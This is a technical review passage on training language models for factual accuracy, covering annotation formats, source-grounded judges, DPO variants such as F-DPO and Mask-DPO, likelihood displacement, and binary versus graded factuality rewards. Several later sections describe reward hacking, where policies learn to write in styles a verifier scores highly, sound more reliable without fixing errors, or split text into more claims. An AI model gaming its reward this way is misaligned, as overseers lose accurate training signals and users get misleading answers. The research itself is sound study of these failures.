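| Comparisons (Wu and colleagues) | About 6 minutes per question | Six comparisons among four answers |
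| Span labels (Wu and colleagues) | About 6 minutes per question | Errors and omissions in one answer, and a corrected version |
| Choice alone (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds per pair | One choice |
| Choice and spans (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 455 seconds per pair | One choice and about ten spans, with reasons |
| Clause check (Krishna and colleagues) | 41 seconds per clause | One verdict, checked against a story of about 5,000 words |
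| MQM (Kocmi and colleagues) | 49 seconds per paragraph | Errors with category and severity |
| Error Span Annotation (Kocmi and colleagues) | 34 seconds per paragraph | Errors with severity, and a score |

In the first two rows, a worker was paid about $1.65 for six minutes' work, either comparing four answers or labelling one. The detailed labels therefore took four times as long per answer, although that time included a rewrite that training on labels doesn't strictly need.

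CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking spans and giving reasons added only 36 seconds, or 9%, to the time for a choice. They suggest that writing reasons down takes little extra effort because choosing between two long answers already forces people to read closely and form reasons. But their annotators marked what they liked and disliked and weren't required to verify each statement, so the extra time covers recording an opinion they had already formed.

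Checking takes much longer. At 41 seconds per clause, verifying the 44 claims in the ten-sentence biography would take half an hour. Krishna and colleagues tried two ways to save time. Judging a random half of the clauses ranked summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but it raised the variation between raters by 30–40%. It also leaves errors in the other half unlabelled, which is a serious problem when the labels are used to penalise errors, though it matters little for ranking summaries. Highlighting relevant passages in the source sped up the first few clauses, but over the whole task accuracy did not improve and the automatic highlights saved no time. Raters said they needed to read the entire document anyway, and searched it hardest when a clause was false, since no single passage proves that something is absent.

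A lighter format can also fail to record errors that raters notice. Kocmi and colleagues replaced a few words of some translations with random ones. MQM raters marked the damaged words 76% of the time. Raters using the lighter format marked them only 56% of the time, yet they scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases. Some apparently saw the damage and lowered the score without marking anything. So an unmarked span doesn't prove that the rater thought it was fine, even when the instructions say to mark every error.

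Training and working habits can matter more than the format. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per paragraph, while an earlier team of MQM raters had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the raters being different people. When their raters marked the same translations again two months later, the new marks overlapped with the original ones only 29% of the time. The MQM experts also cost twice as much per hour.

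Raters mark errors faster when they start from errors proposed by a model. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), such proposals raised the number of errors marked per segment from 0.5 to 1.6 and cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds. But raters may accept proposed errors that are wrong. When Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among real ones, translators left 13% of the false marks untouched for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one translator left 79%. In training data, each remaining false mark penalizes correct text.

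### Checking with and without a source

Some errors can't be found by reading the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A model acting as judge checked this cautious reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it was also given the passages, it detected that the first one listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

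The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, using three judges whose prices differ by a factor of at least ten: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed, which is 0.5 for guessing. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. If a judge errs equally often on both kinds of claim, that is an increase from about 0.02 bits per claim to about 0.25. Three judges are a small sample, and Kumar and colleagues describe the flat scores without a document as a plateau over a narrow range, not a limit on what a better-informed model could do from memory.

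A judge without the source can miss errors, and it can also flag correct sentences as wrong. On news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the wrong sentences without seeing the article, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Sentence labels from the judge without the article would therefore penalise most of the true text. This is worse in a detailed format than in a crude one, because the labels would train the model against specific correct sentences.

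The kind of source also matters. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini a correct human-written summary alongside the article, false alarms rose from 31% to 70%. A good summary omits many true details, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from it as unsupported. Supplying the correct answer did help on questions that had only one. For answers based on retrieved passages, the judge needed only the three source sentences nearest each claim, or 11% of the text, to find 98% of the errors it found with the full text, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

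People also do well when they have the evidence. Krishna and colleagues' raters judged 93% of clauses correctly in a test where half contained a planted error, such as a swapped name or an added negation. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Both tasks are easier than finding an unknown error in a chatbot's answer. The *Halluscoring 2026* annotators also followed a rule not to count a wrong answer as a hallucination if it showed uncertainty, so their labels depend partly on tone.

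Search helps when no one has collected the evidence in advance. *CANDY* (2025) tested people of different education levels on Chinese news claims, with GPT-4o as an assistant. On claims from after the model's training data ended, they were right 74–83% of the time with GPT-4o alone and 77–87% when it could also search the web. Experts can also know things that published sources don't include. Cecil and Freedman found that cases where medical experts reported an error and fact-checkers saw none were about twice as common as the reverse. In 12% of their judgments, though, the experts said they would need to do more research before deciding.

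Access to a source helps only if the judge reads it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that turning on search raised models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. But given the same search results, models varied widely in how often they answered without opening a page, from 3% to 76% of the time. Answers that relied only on search snippets cited a source unfaithfully in 6.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened the page it cited.

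## Pairwise preferences and pairs that differ only at the error

A rater who compares two biographies of Glover Teixeira leaves a record with three parts: the prompt, the biography that won and the one that lost. Most training programs interpret such records with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that an answer wins more often the further its quality exceeds its rival's:

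P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A reward model learns r from the recorded choices by minimising the average of

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost.

Suppose biography A gives the wrong year, 2023, for Teixeira's citizenship but describes his fights vividly, while B has the right year and reads like a list. The rater prefers A. A reward model that scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5 gives this preference a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%, so the loss is 0.47. Training pushes A's score up and B's down with equal strength, in proportion to the 38% probability that the model gave to a preference for B. The push weakens as the gap between the scores grows. At a gap of 3, that probability is only 5%, so training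 on this comparison changes the scores little.

### What happens to a false date

If B had contained the same wrong year, the reward model could not have learned anything about the error from the comparison. Suppose the reward model deducts d points for the error from scores r_A and r_B. The difference between the scores is then (r_A − d) − (r_B − d) = r_A − r_B, so the loss doesn't depend on d. Shared errors are common because both answers usually come from the same model, so comparisons carry the least information about the errors that model makes most consistently. If it writes the wrong year 90% of the time, for example, both answers contain the error in 81% of pairs.

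No score means "true", and scores for different prompts can't be compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions predict the same choices if their difference depends only on the prompt. So scores of 2 for a biography of Teixeira and −1 for a biography of someone else don't show which is more accurate. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero, but a score of zero then means only that a response is average.

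This is harmless for ranking answers to a single prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that both reward functions lead to the same best policy. But it matters when every available answer is false, because a comparison always has a winner. If the model knows nothing about an obscure fighter, training makes the most appealing wrong biography more likely. An admission of ignorance can win only if the model sometimes writes one and raters prefer it.

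Finally, the winning answer, A, included the wrong year. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter example. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model answers that it is Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", and another answers "Canberra". A rater who favours the fuller and more confident answer records a preference for a falsehood. A reward model may or may not connect the higher score with the name of the city, but training the policy directly on the pair unavoidably makes that connection.

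### How DPO treats the tokens

DPO skips the reward model by using the missing zero point. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its frozen copy:

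L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the update gives every token the same weight. At the start of training the policy equals its frozen copy, so both terms are zero and the weight is β × σ(0), which is 0.05 with the common choice β = 0.1. The update pushes up the log-probability of every token in biography A with that weight, including "2023", and pushes down the log-probability of every token in biography B with the same weight, including "2020".

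If the two biographies open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly, because the same tokens follow the same context. After the first difference, the contexts differ, so the pushes on a sentence that appears word for word in both answers only partly cancel. One preference label therefore affects everything from the first difference to the end.

Even when the rater chooses B because of its date, DPO may barely change the probability of the wrong year. As with a reward model, the pair's weight shrinks as the gap between the two terms grows, and at a gap of 3 it is about a tenth of its initial value. With β = 0.1, reaching that gap requires a total change of 30 in the log-probabilities. For two biographies of 250 tokens each, a shift of 0.06 per token is enough, which changes each token's probability by about 6%. The pair then has little further effect on training, although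 the wrong year is only slightly less likely than before.

In two experiments, training on ordinary preferences made models less accurate. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and measured the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual reliability. That share rose in five of the seven models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B. However, they had balanced the training data across combinations of true and false answers, so the preferred answer was probably false more often than in an ordinary dataset.

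In an earlier experiment, Lin, Gao and colleagues (*FLAME*, 2024) trained Llama-2 70B on pairs of answers that a version of the same model had ranked by how well they followed instructions. The average number of correct claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, while the average number of false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0. The ranking favoured long, detailed answers, and the added detail was more often false than true.

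### Letting a fact check choose the winner

One remedy is to keep the pairwise comparison but have a fact check pick the winner. Style then no longer decides the label, and in the ten-sentence model a comparison carries 0.69 bits of information about errors instead of 0.02.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues established the method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a Llama model write ten short biographies for each of 296 people and scored every biography with FActScore. This gave up to 45 pairs per person. They marked the higher-scoring biography in each pair as preferred, then trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

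They also tried a version without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered the question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed with the most common one became the claim's score. On biographies of 59 other people, Llama-2 7B gave these results:

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
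| Meta's chat version, trained on human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Pairs ranked by the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the winners and to produce this table, so the model could have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. They therefore had people check biographies from the older Llama-1, who judged 58% of the facts correct before the training and 85% after it. The confidence method gives a wrong year the highest possible score if the model produces that year 20 times out of 20, so it can discourage only the errors that the model makes inconsistently.

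Training on pairs of whole answers changes more than the facts a model states, even when a fact check determines which answer is preferred. For 31 of 40 questions, GPT-4 judged Llama-1's answers less conversational after training, although nobody had asked for a drier style. Answers with fewer errors probably tended to be drier, and DPO raised the probability of every token in them.

Lin and colleagues tried to limit such side effects by making the two answers in a pair more alike. They used factual pairs only for prompts that call for facts, and discarded any pair whose answers differed by more than half a point on a five-point instruction-following scale. Adding the remaining pairs to the ordinary ones cut false claims per biography from 35.0 to 30.3, while correct claims fell only from 24.6 to 23.7. The model followed instructions about as well as before.

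Preference training can make a model less accurate even when the winners are more accurate than the losers. In a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues gave the model retrieved documents when it wrote the winning biographies but not the losing ones. The winners averaged 15.9 false claims and the losers 22.0. After DPO on these pairs, the model wrote 34.9 false claims per biography. Training instead on pairs of the model's own unaided biographies, ranked by FActScore, slightly reduced its false claims, to 20.7. Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to the winners containing facts the model didn't know, which taught it to write as if it had documents to consult and to make up details when it had none.

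Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, starts from an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual (h = 0) or hallucinated (h = 1). If the winner is hallucinated and the loser isn't, the method swaps them. It then subtracts a penalty from the quantity inside the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β (m − λ(h_l − h_w)) )

Here m is the policy's log-probability margin between winner and loser, relative to the frozen copy. After the swap, the penalty applies only when the winner is factual and the loser is not. The weight on such a pair stays high until m exceeds λ, so a large λ keeps the policy learning from it for longer. With λ = 100, Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate was 8.2%, compared with 23.8% for ordinary DPO. Swapping alone reduced it to 17.6%, and the penalty alone to 15.0%.

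GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, though its scores correlated at 0.8 with human scores on a sample. F-DPO also did better on a separate test, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

When both answers are hallucinated, F-DPO keeps the original preference, so it still trains the model to prefer a false answer. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that these pairs are worth keeping, because without them the hallucination rate of their best model rose from 0.8% to 2.4%. Their results for the other models are less clear. Of the five models they retrained without such pairs, two hallucinated less, and four received higher average factuality scores. Removing the pairs also reduced the dataset from 45,000 pairs to 35,000.

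### Masking sentences inside a pair

All these methods still give one label to a whole answer. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep the pair but choose which of its sentences the policy learns from. The policy writes several answers to a question, and a model called ANAH-v2, trained to detect hallucinations, labels each sentence. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences wins and the one with the lowest share loses. The method then replaces the two sums in the DPO loss with partial ones:

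M_w = Σ log[π(s_i)/π_ref(s_i)], over the correct sentences s_i of the winner

M_l = Σ log[π(s_j)/π_ref(s_j)], over the incorrect sentences s_j of the loser

L = −log σ(β M_w − β M_l)

Each sentence's probability depends on the prompt and all earlier sentences, including those that the sums leave out. Suppose the winner has nine correct sentences and one false one, and the loser has six correct and four false. DPO pushes up the probability of all ten sentences in the winner and pushes down all ten in the loser, while Mask-DPO pushes up only the winner's nine correct sentences and pushes down only the loser's four false ones.

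Shared errors also no longer cancel. If both answers contain the wrong year, the method ignores the winner's copy and penalises the loser's. It neither penalises nor rewards a false sentence that appears only in the winner. It still works on whole sentences, so penalising a partly false one also makes its true part less likely.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others, on topics that the training questions did not cover:

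| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% |
| DPO on the same kind of pairs | 447 | 206 | 68.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% |

The model trained with masking produced 22% fewer incorrect sentences and 23% more correct ones than the model trained with ordinary DPO. The increase in correct sentences would be expected if ordinary DPO had been discouraging true sentences in losing answers. Both the training labels and these scores came from ANAH-v2, though, and the advantage on the same questions is smaller when measured with FActScore, at 25.6% for masking and 23.4% for ordinary DPO.

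Part of the improvement comes from the model making fewer claims. In biographies, which were absent from the training data, the share of supported claims rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same model, reached 38.0% and kept 15.9 correct claims per biography.

Because the test topics were new, the model can't have improved just by memorising corrections. More varied topics helped more than extra questions on the same ones. Training on a third of the topics gave 65.0%, while training on all the topics with a third of the questions gave 69.0%. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on one topic also helps the model distinguish between related topics that it confuses. They found some support for this: training on the topics closest to the test topics in the model's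 own representations gave 73.4%, against 68.9% for the most distant ones.

Mask-DPO reports the same problem with reference documents that Lin and colleagues found. When the model had a reference document in its prompt for the winning answers but not the losing ones, its score after training fell to 39.4%, below its score before training. Masking sentences can keep training from penalising true sentences in a losing answer, but it doesn't help when the winning answer is full of facts the policy hasn't learned.

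### Pairs that differ in one place

Another approach, which needs no masking, is to correct only the error and record the corrected version as the winner. In the biography with the wrong year, this means changing "2023" to "2020". Everything before the year cancels in the loss. The two texts differ only at the error, so the label can't reflect tone, length or any other claim.

A comparison built this way is in effect a critique stored as a preference. It shows both where the error is and what should replace it, which is more than the one bit a label can carry. Almost all of that information, including the roughly 10 bits that a correction conveys, is in the difference between the two texts, because whoever made the pair had to find the error and look up the right year.

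Researchers built such pairs for two related tasks in 2026. *HII-DPO* (2026) trains models to describe images. The model writes both descriptions in a pair, and the method looks for pairs that are identical up to one sentence, where one description is accurate and the other mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

*EAVer*, the agent that checks long answers claim by claim, builds its training pairs even more strictly. One side of each pair is the complete record of a check, including all searches and notes, and the other is a copy with only the wrong verdicts corrected. Two independent runs would also have differed in how many searches they made, which documents they found and how they split the answer into claims. Of the 794 pairs, 405 change a verdict from supported to unsupported and 389 do the reverse. Without that balance, the checker could have satisfied most pairs by calling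 every claim unsupported.

CH-Wang and colleagues tested single-edit pairs on long answers. They sampled Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and papers about AI, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B answered with the document in its prompt. Annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 answers and gave reasons. The same Llama model then revised each answer from left to right, addressing one complaint at a time. The researchers paired each new version with the one before it and treated the new version as preferred.

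The researchers trained the model on several kinds of pairs. Four people then made 263 comparisons of the results on 40 new questions, and a GPT-4 judge made another 2,898 on 138 questions. The scores are in Elo, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Amount | Elo from people | Elo from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
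| Imitation of the final rewrites | 277 answers | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two ordinary answers, ranked by annotators | 277 pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 pairs | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 pairs | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, random sample | 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point gap between ordinary pairs and all the stepwise edits corresponds to a 73% win rate. Because there were so few human comparisons, the 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate between 51% and 81%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead is 207 to 291 points. This makes it more likely that the advantage is real, although GPT-4's preferences are not the same as people's.

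The 22-point lead of stepwise edits over full rewrites is well within the noise for both kinds of judge. A full rewrite changes about five passages at once, so the experiment gives no good evidence that isolating each edit helps. It does suggest that rewriting an answer in response to specific complaints produces better pairs than sampling two answers and ranking them. Some of that difference may come from the training loss, because the team used the best one for each kind of pair, which was DPO for the ordinary answers and a variant called APO-down for all the edited ones.

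The experiment also did not measure accuracy. Judges chose the answer they preferred overall, and annotators could dislike a passage for any of 19 reasons, from wordiness to a lack of depth. Only three concerned accuracy: a false statement, a claim credited to the wrong source, and a misrepresentation of a source. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the edits, and an automatic check confirmed that each step changed only one part of the text but did not test whether the new wording was true. CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method would improve frontier models.

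### When both probabilities fall

The team avoided DPO for the edited pairs because using it to train on stepwise edits could make the model degenerate completely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing answers. If the winner's log-probability falls by 4 and the loser's by 10, the gap widens by 6 and the loss improves, although the policy is now less likely to write the winning answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Since probabilities add up to one, some other text must have become more likely.

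When a pair differs only in a year, the change of 30 in relative log-probability that two ordinary biographies can spread over 500 tokens has to come from the year and the words that follow it. A policy that already gives the right year a probability of one half can raise its log-probability by at most 0.69, so most of the remaining change has to come from making the wrong year less likely. The loss keeps falling long after the wrong year's probability has become negligible.

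Razin and colleagues studied the problem using a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Training on "Yes" over "No" also lowered the probability of "Yes", but the lost probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes".

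Their explanation involves the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. When "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the policy in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two vectors are similar, and subtraction removes what they share, so the remaining direction may have little to do with "No". The update also favours any third token whose vector points in that direction, which can include a token with the opposite meaning.

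The right and wrong years in a correction are more like "No" and "Never" than "Yes" and "No", because both are recent and both fit the sentence. By the same reasoning, training a policy to prefer "2020" over "2023" could make it rarely write 2023 but write 2018 instead, which is also wrong. Razin and colleagues didn't test factual corrections, so how often this happens is an open question.

In one experiment, two chat models each wrote pairs of replies to unsafe requests, and refusals were preferred to compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so the preferred and rejected replies were very similar. DPO on this data cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make it refuse.

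To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a score from their theory. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each token of the winner, and H⁻ the same sum for the loser. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. Higher scores mean greater similarity. On two public datasets, the higher the scores of the pairs used for training, the further the winners' probabilities fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, although earlier work had blamed it. That doesn't clear one-word corrections. Ordinary preference data probably contains few pairs so close, and when two answers of equal length differ in one word, H⁺ and H⁻ nearly coincide. Their CHES is then close to zero, whereas unrelated answers of that length would usually score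 well below it.

Razin and colleagues' preferred remedy was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. This raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. For factual errors the filter would be self-defeating, because it would remove the pairs that isolate an error and keep those that differ in many other ways.

A different remedy adds an imitation term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the winner. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop but improved refusals less than filtering did. With factual corrections, the term can also reinforce errors, because it applies to every token of the winner. If someone corrects the year but overlooks a false birthplace, the term rewards the model for repeating that birthplace.

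Other losses target closely matched pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues tried three of them before settling on APO-down, and they consider the right way to train on revisions an open question. Whichever loss a developer uses, they also have to check whether the probability of the right year went up, because the gap between the two answers is not enough to show that a correction has worked.

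## Ratings and whole-answer factuality scores

If two biographies give the same wrong year, the error has no effect on the outcome of a comparison between them, but both can lose points for it when a rater scores each one separately. Developers use four kinds of score for a single answer: an overall quality rating, a rating for correctness alone, the share of claims that evidence supports, and a verdict on the whole answer.

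The ten-sentence biography of Glover Teixeira has about 44 claims, one of them false. A judge who notices the wrong year might record any of these:

| Score | Value for the biography | What else could produce the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 4 | Dull prose with every fact right |
| Correctness, 0 to 4 | 3 | A missing fact |
| Claim share | 98% | Any other single false claim |
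| Whole-answer verdict | Fail | Forty false claims |

None of these numbers shows where the error is, because an equally serious error in another sentence would produce the same number. The last two scoring methods often locate the error, but GRPO receives only the final number. A claim-share program labels all 44 claims before it averages them, and a verifier may write out the contradiction it found before it returns a 0.

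### Ratings against comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model. People scored single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, people picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer scored higher. These converted ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons for 59.4% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both tasks for 42,000 pairs, the disagreement rate was 58%.

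Of the 59 percentage points of disagreement, 45 come from pairs where one format recorded a tie and the other a winner. The ratings and the comparison gave opposite winners in only 14% of the human pairs. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the combined verdict of three others, with half credit when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63%, so changing the format altered the outcome about as much as changing the rater did.

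Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did, in 41% of the human pairs compared with 31%. If a rater gives two biographies 5 out of 7 and only one has a wrong year, the ratings don't reflect the error, whereas someone who has to choose may look for a reason to prefer one.

A test can also favour the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback that the test uses. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Random Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2%, and the comparisons model's picks 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models improved the win rate by similar amounts, 5 points for ratings and 4.3 for comparisons. Neither test measured factual accuracy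 separately.

### Correctness scores and strength of preference

Nvidia's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets give each answer five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because correctness has its own score, a lively biography with one wrong year can get 3 for correctness and still get 4 for coherence. Developers can also give correctness more weight in training.

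The separate correctness score is still imprecise. The instructions define correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so leaving out a title fight and getting its date wrong both lower the score. Raters also struggle to judge each attribute separately, as Hosking and colleagues showed with off-topic texts.

HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3 also record how strongly raters preferred one answer, with seven labels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Earlier methods converted such labels into numbers by hand. One version that Meta tried for Llama 2 required the winner's score to lead by 3 for the strongest preference, and by 2, 1 or 0 for weaker ones. Afsharrad and colleagues learn these numbers from the data instead. Let s be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. Six thresholds divide the possible values of s into seven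 intervals, one per label, and the model gives a label the probability

P(label) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

An ordinary comparison always pushes the winner's score further above the loser's. With this formula, the label "slightly better" pushes s towards the middle of its interval, which narrows the gap if it has grown too large.

A Llama-3.1-8B reward model trained this way on HelpSteer2 ranked 282 pairs wrongly on a standard test, compared with 433 for one trained on plain comparisons. The average score gap in the wrongly ranked pairs was also smaller, at 0.5 compared with 3.8. Part of that difference may arise because the method penalises large thresholds, which limits the scale of the scores. On 448 new pairs, the model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to an already trained reward model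 gave at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

These labels help a reward model distinguish a serious fault from a trivial one, provided that raters noticed it. A strong preference may still have nothing to do with facts. The researchers also tested noisy labels and found that shifting labels by one level barely affected accuracy, because the thresholds adjusted. Harsh or lenient raters may therefore do little harm. But adjusting the thresholds can't recover errors that raters consistently overlook, such as wrong years.

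### A fact check with two levels

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared three whole-answer rewards on two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. They selected prompts from real chatbot conversations that called for facts and saved up to ten web pages for each one. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO updated it using one of these scores:

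- A language model acting as a quality judge rated the answer from 0 to 10.
- A claim-share program split the answer into claims, checked each against the saved pages, and returned the percentage supported.
- A verifier read the whole answer with the eight most relevant passages, and returned 0 if it found a contradiction and 1 if it didn't.

Under the third reward, a statement that the passages didn't mention cost nothing, and neither did "I don't know". These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

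| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality judge, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Claim share | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction, 0 or 1 | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness as a model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model, with another language model as the judge.

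What the judge checked mattered more than how many levels its scale had. The quality judge could give eleven scores, and training on them made long answers less accurate. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised this judge's score by only 0.1. The two document-based rewards greatly reduced unsupported claims and finished within about three points of each other, although one was a percentage and the other a single bit. DPO on pairs ranked by claim share reached only 53.4%.

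The binary reward led to a slightly lower error rate than the claim-share reward, even though the test counted unsupported claims, which the claim-share reward measures directly. Nearly all of the difference came from biographies, where the error rate was 45.8% with the binary reward and 51.7% with the claim-share reward. On other topics people ask chatbots about, the rates were 29.2% and 29.5%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the overall difference was larger, at 37.7% against 46.9%.

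The model trained with the binary reward mostly left out claims it would have got wrong. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Its answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, and it won almost as often as before.

The model learned to decline some short questions. It said it didn't know on 55% of PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, and on 28% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. When required to answer every question, it was right about as often as before training, so it hadn't forgotten facts.

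### Why the binary reward worked

The two rewards differed in more than their scale, so the comparison alone doesn't show that one bit is better than a percentage. The claim-share program judged claims separately and penalised those without support, while the binary verifier read the answer as a whole and penalised only contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three variants to separate these features, but plotted the results without giving numbers.

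One variant turned the claim share into a pass or fail at 50%. This two-level score was still sensitive to writing style and still made answers less helpful. Another variant kept the percentage but counted every claim that the documents did not contradict. The policy then produced true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

The third variant comes closest to testing the effect of the number of levels. The same verifier read the same kind of passages but scored factuality from 0 to 10. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier scored highly, and the researchers concluded that the binary version was better. However, the extra levels represented the verifier's confidence rather than the number of errors. A score of 3 or 4 meant it was moderately sure there was an error, and 8 to 10 meant it was very sure there was none. A policy could therefore raise its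 reward by sounding more reliable without correcting anything. The experiment does not show how a 0-to-10 scale based on the number or seriousness of errors would perform.

GRPO can exaggerate small differences in a fine-grained score. Suppose each of eight biographies has one false claim, but the program happens to split four of them into 40 claims and the other four into 48. Their shares of true claims are 97.5% and 97.9%. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the first four have an advantage of −1 and the others +1, so the policy learns to write text that splits into more claims. With a binary reward, all eight biographies fail and the policy doesn't change.

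The binary reward also treats all failing answers alike. If two of eight answers pass, each gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other six each get −0.58 whether they contain one error or twenty. With an ideal judge, every answer would fail in most groups of very long answers, and those groups would provide no training signal. This verifier was more lenient, because it passed a false statement unless one of the eight passages contradicted it.

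### What keeps the answers informative

Suppose a policy adds a sentence with probability q of passing the check. This multiplies the whole answer's chance of passing by q, which is at most 1. So adding information never raises the expected binary reward, and a policy that maximized only this reward would write as little as possible.

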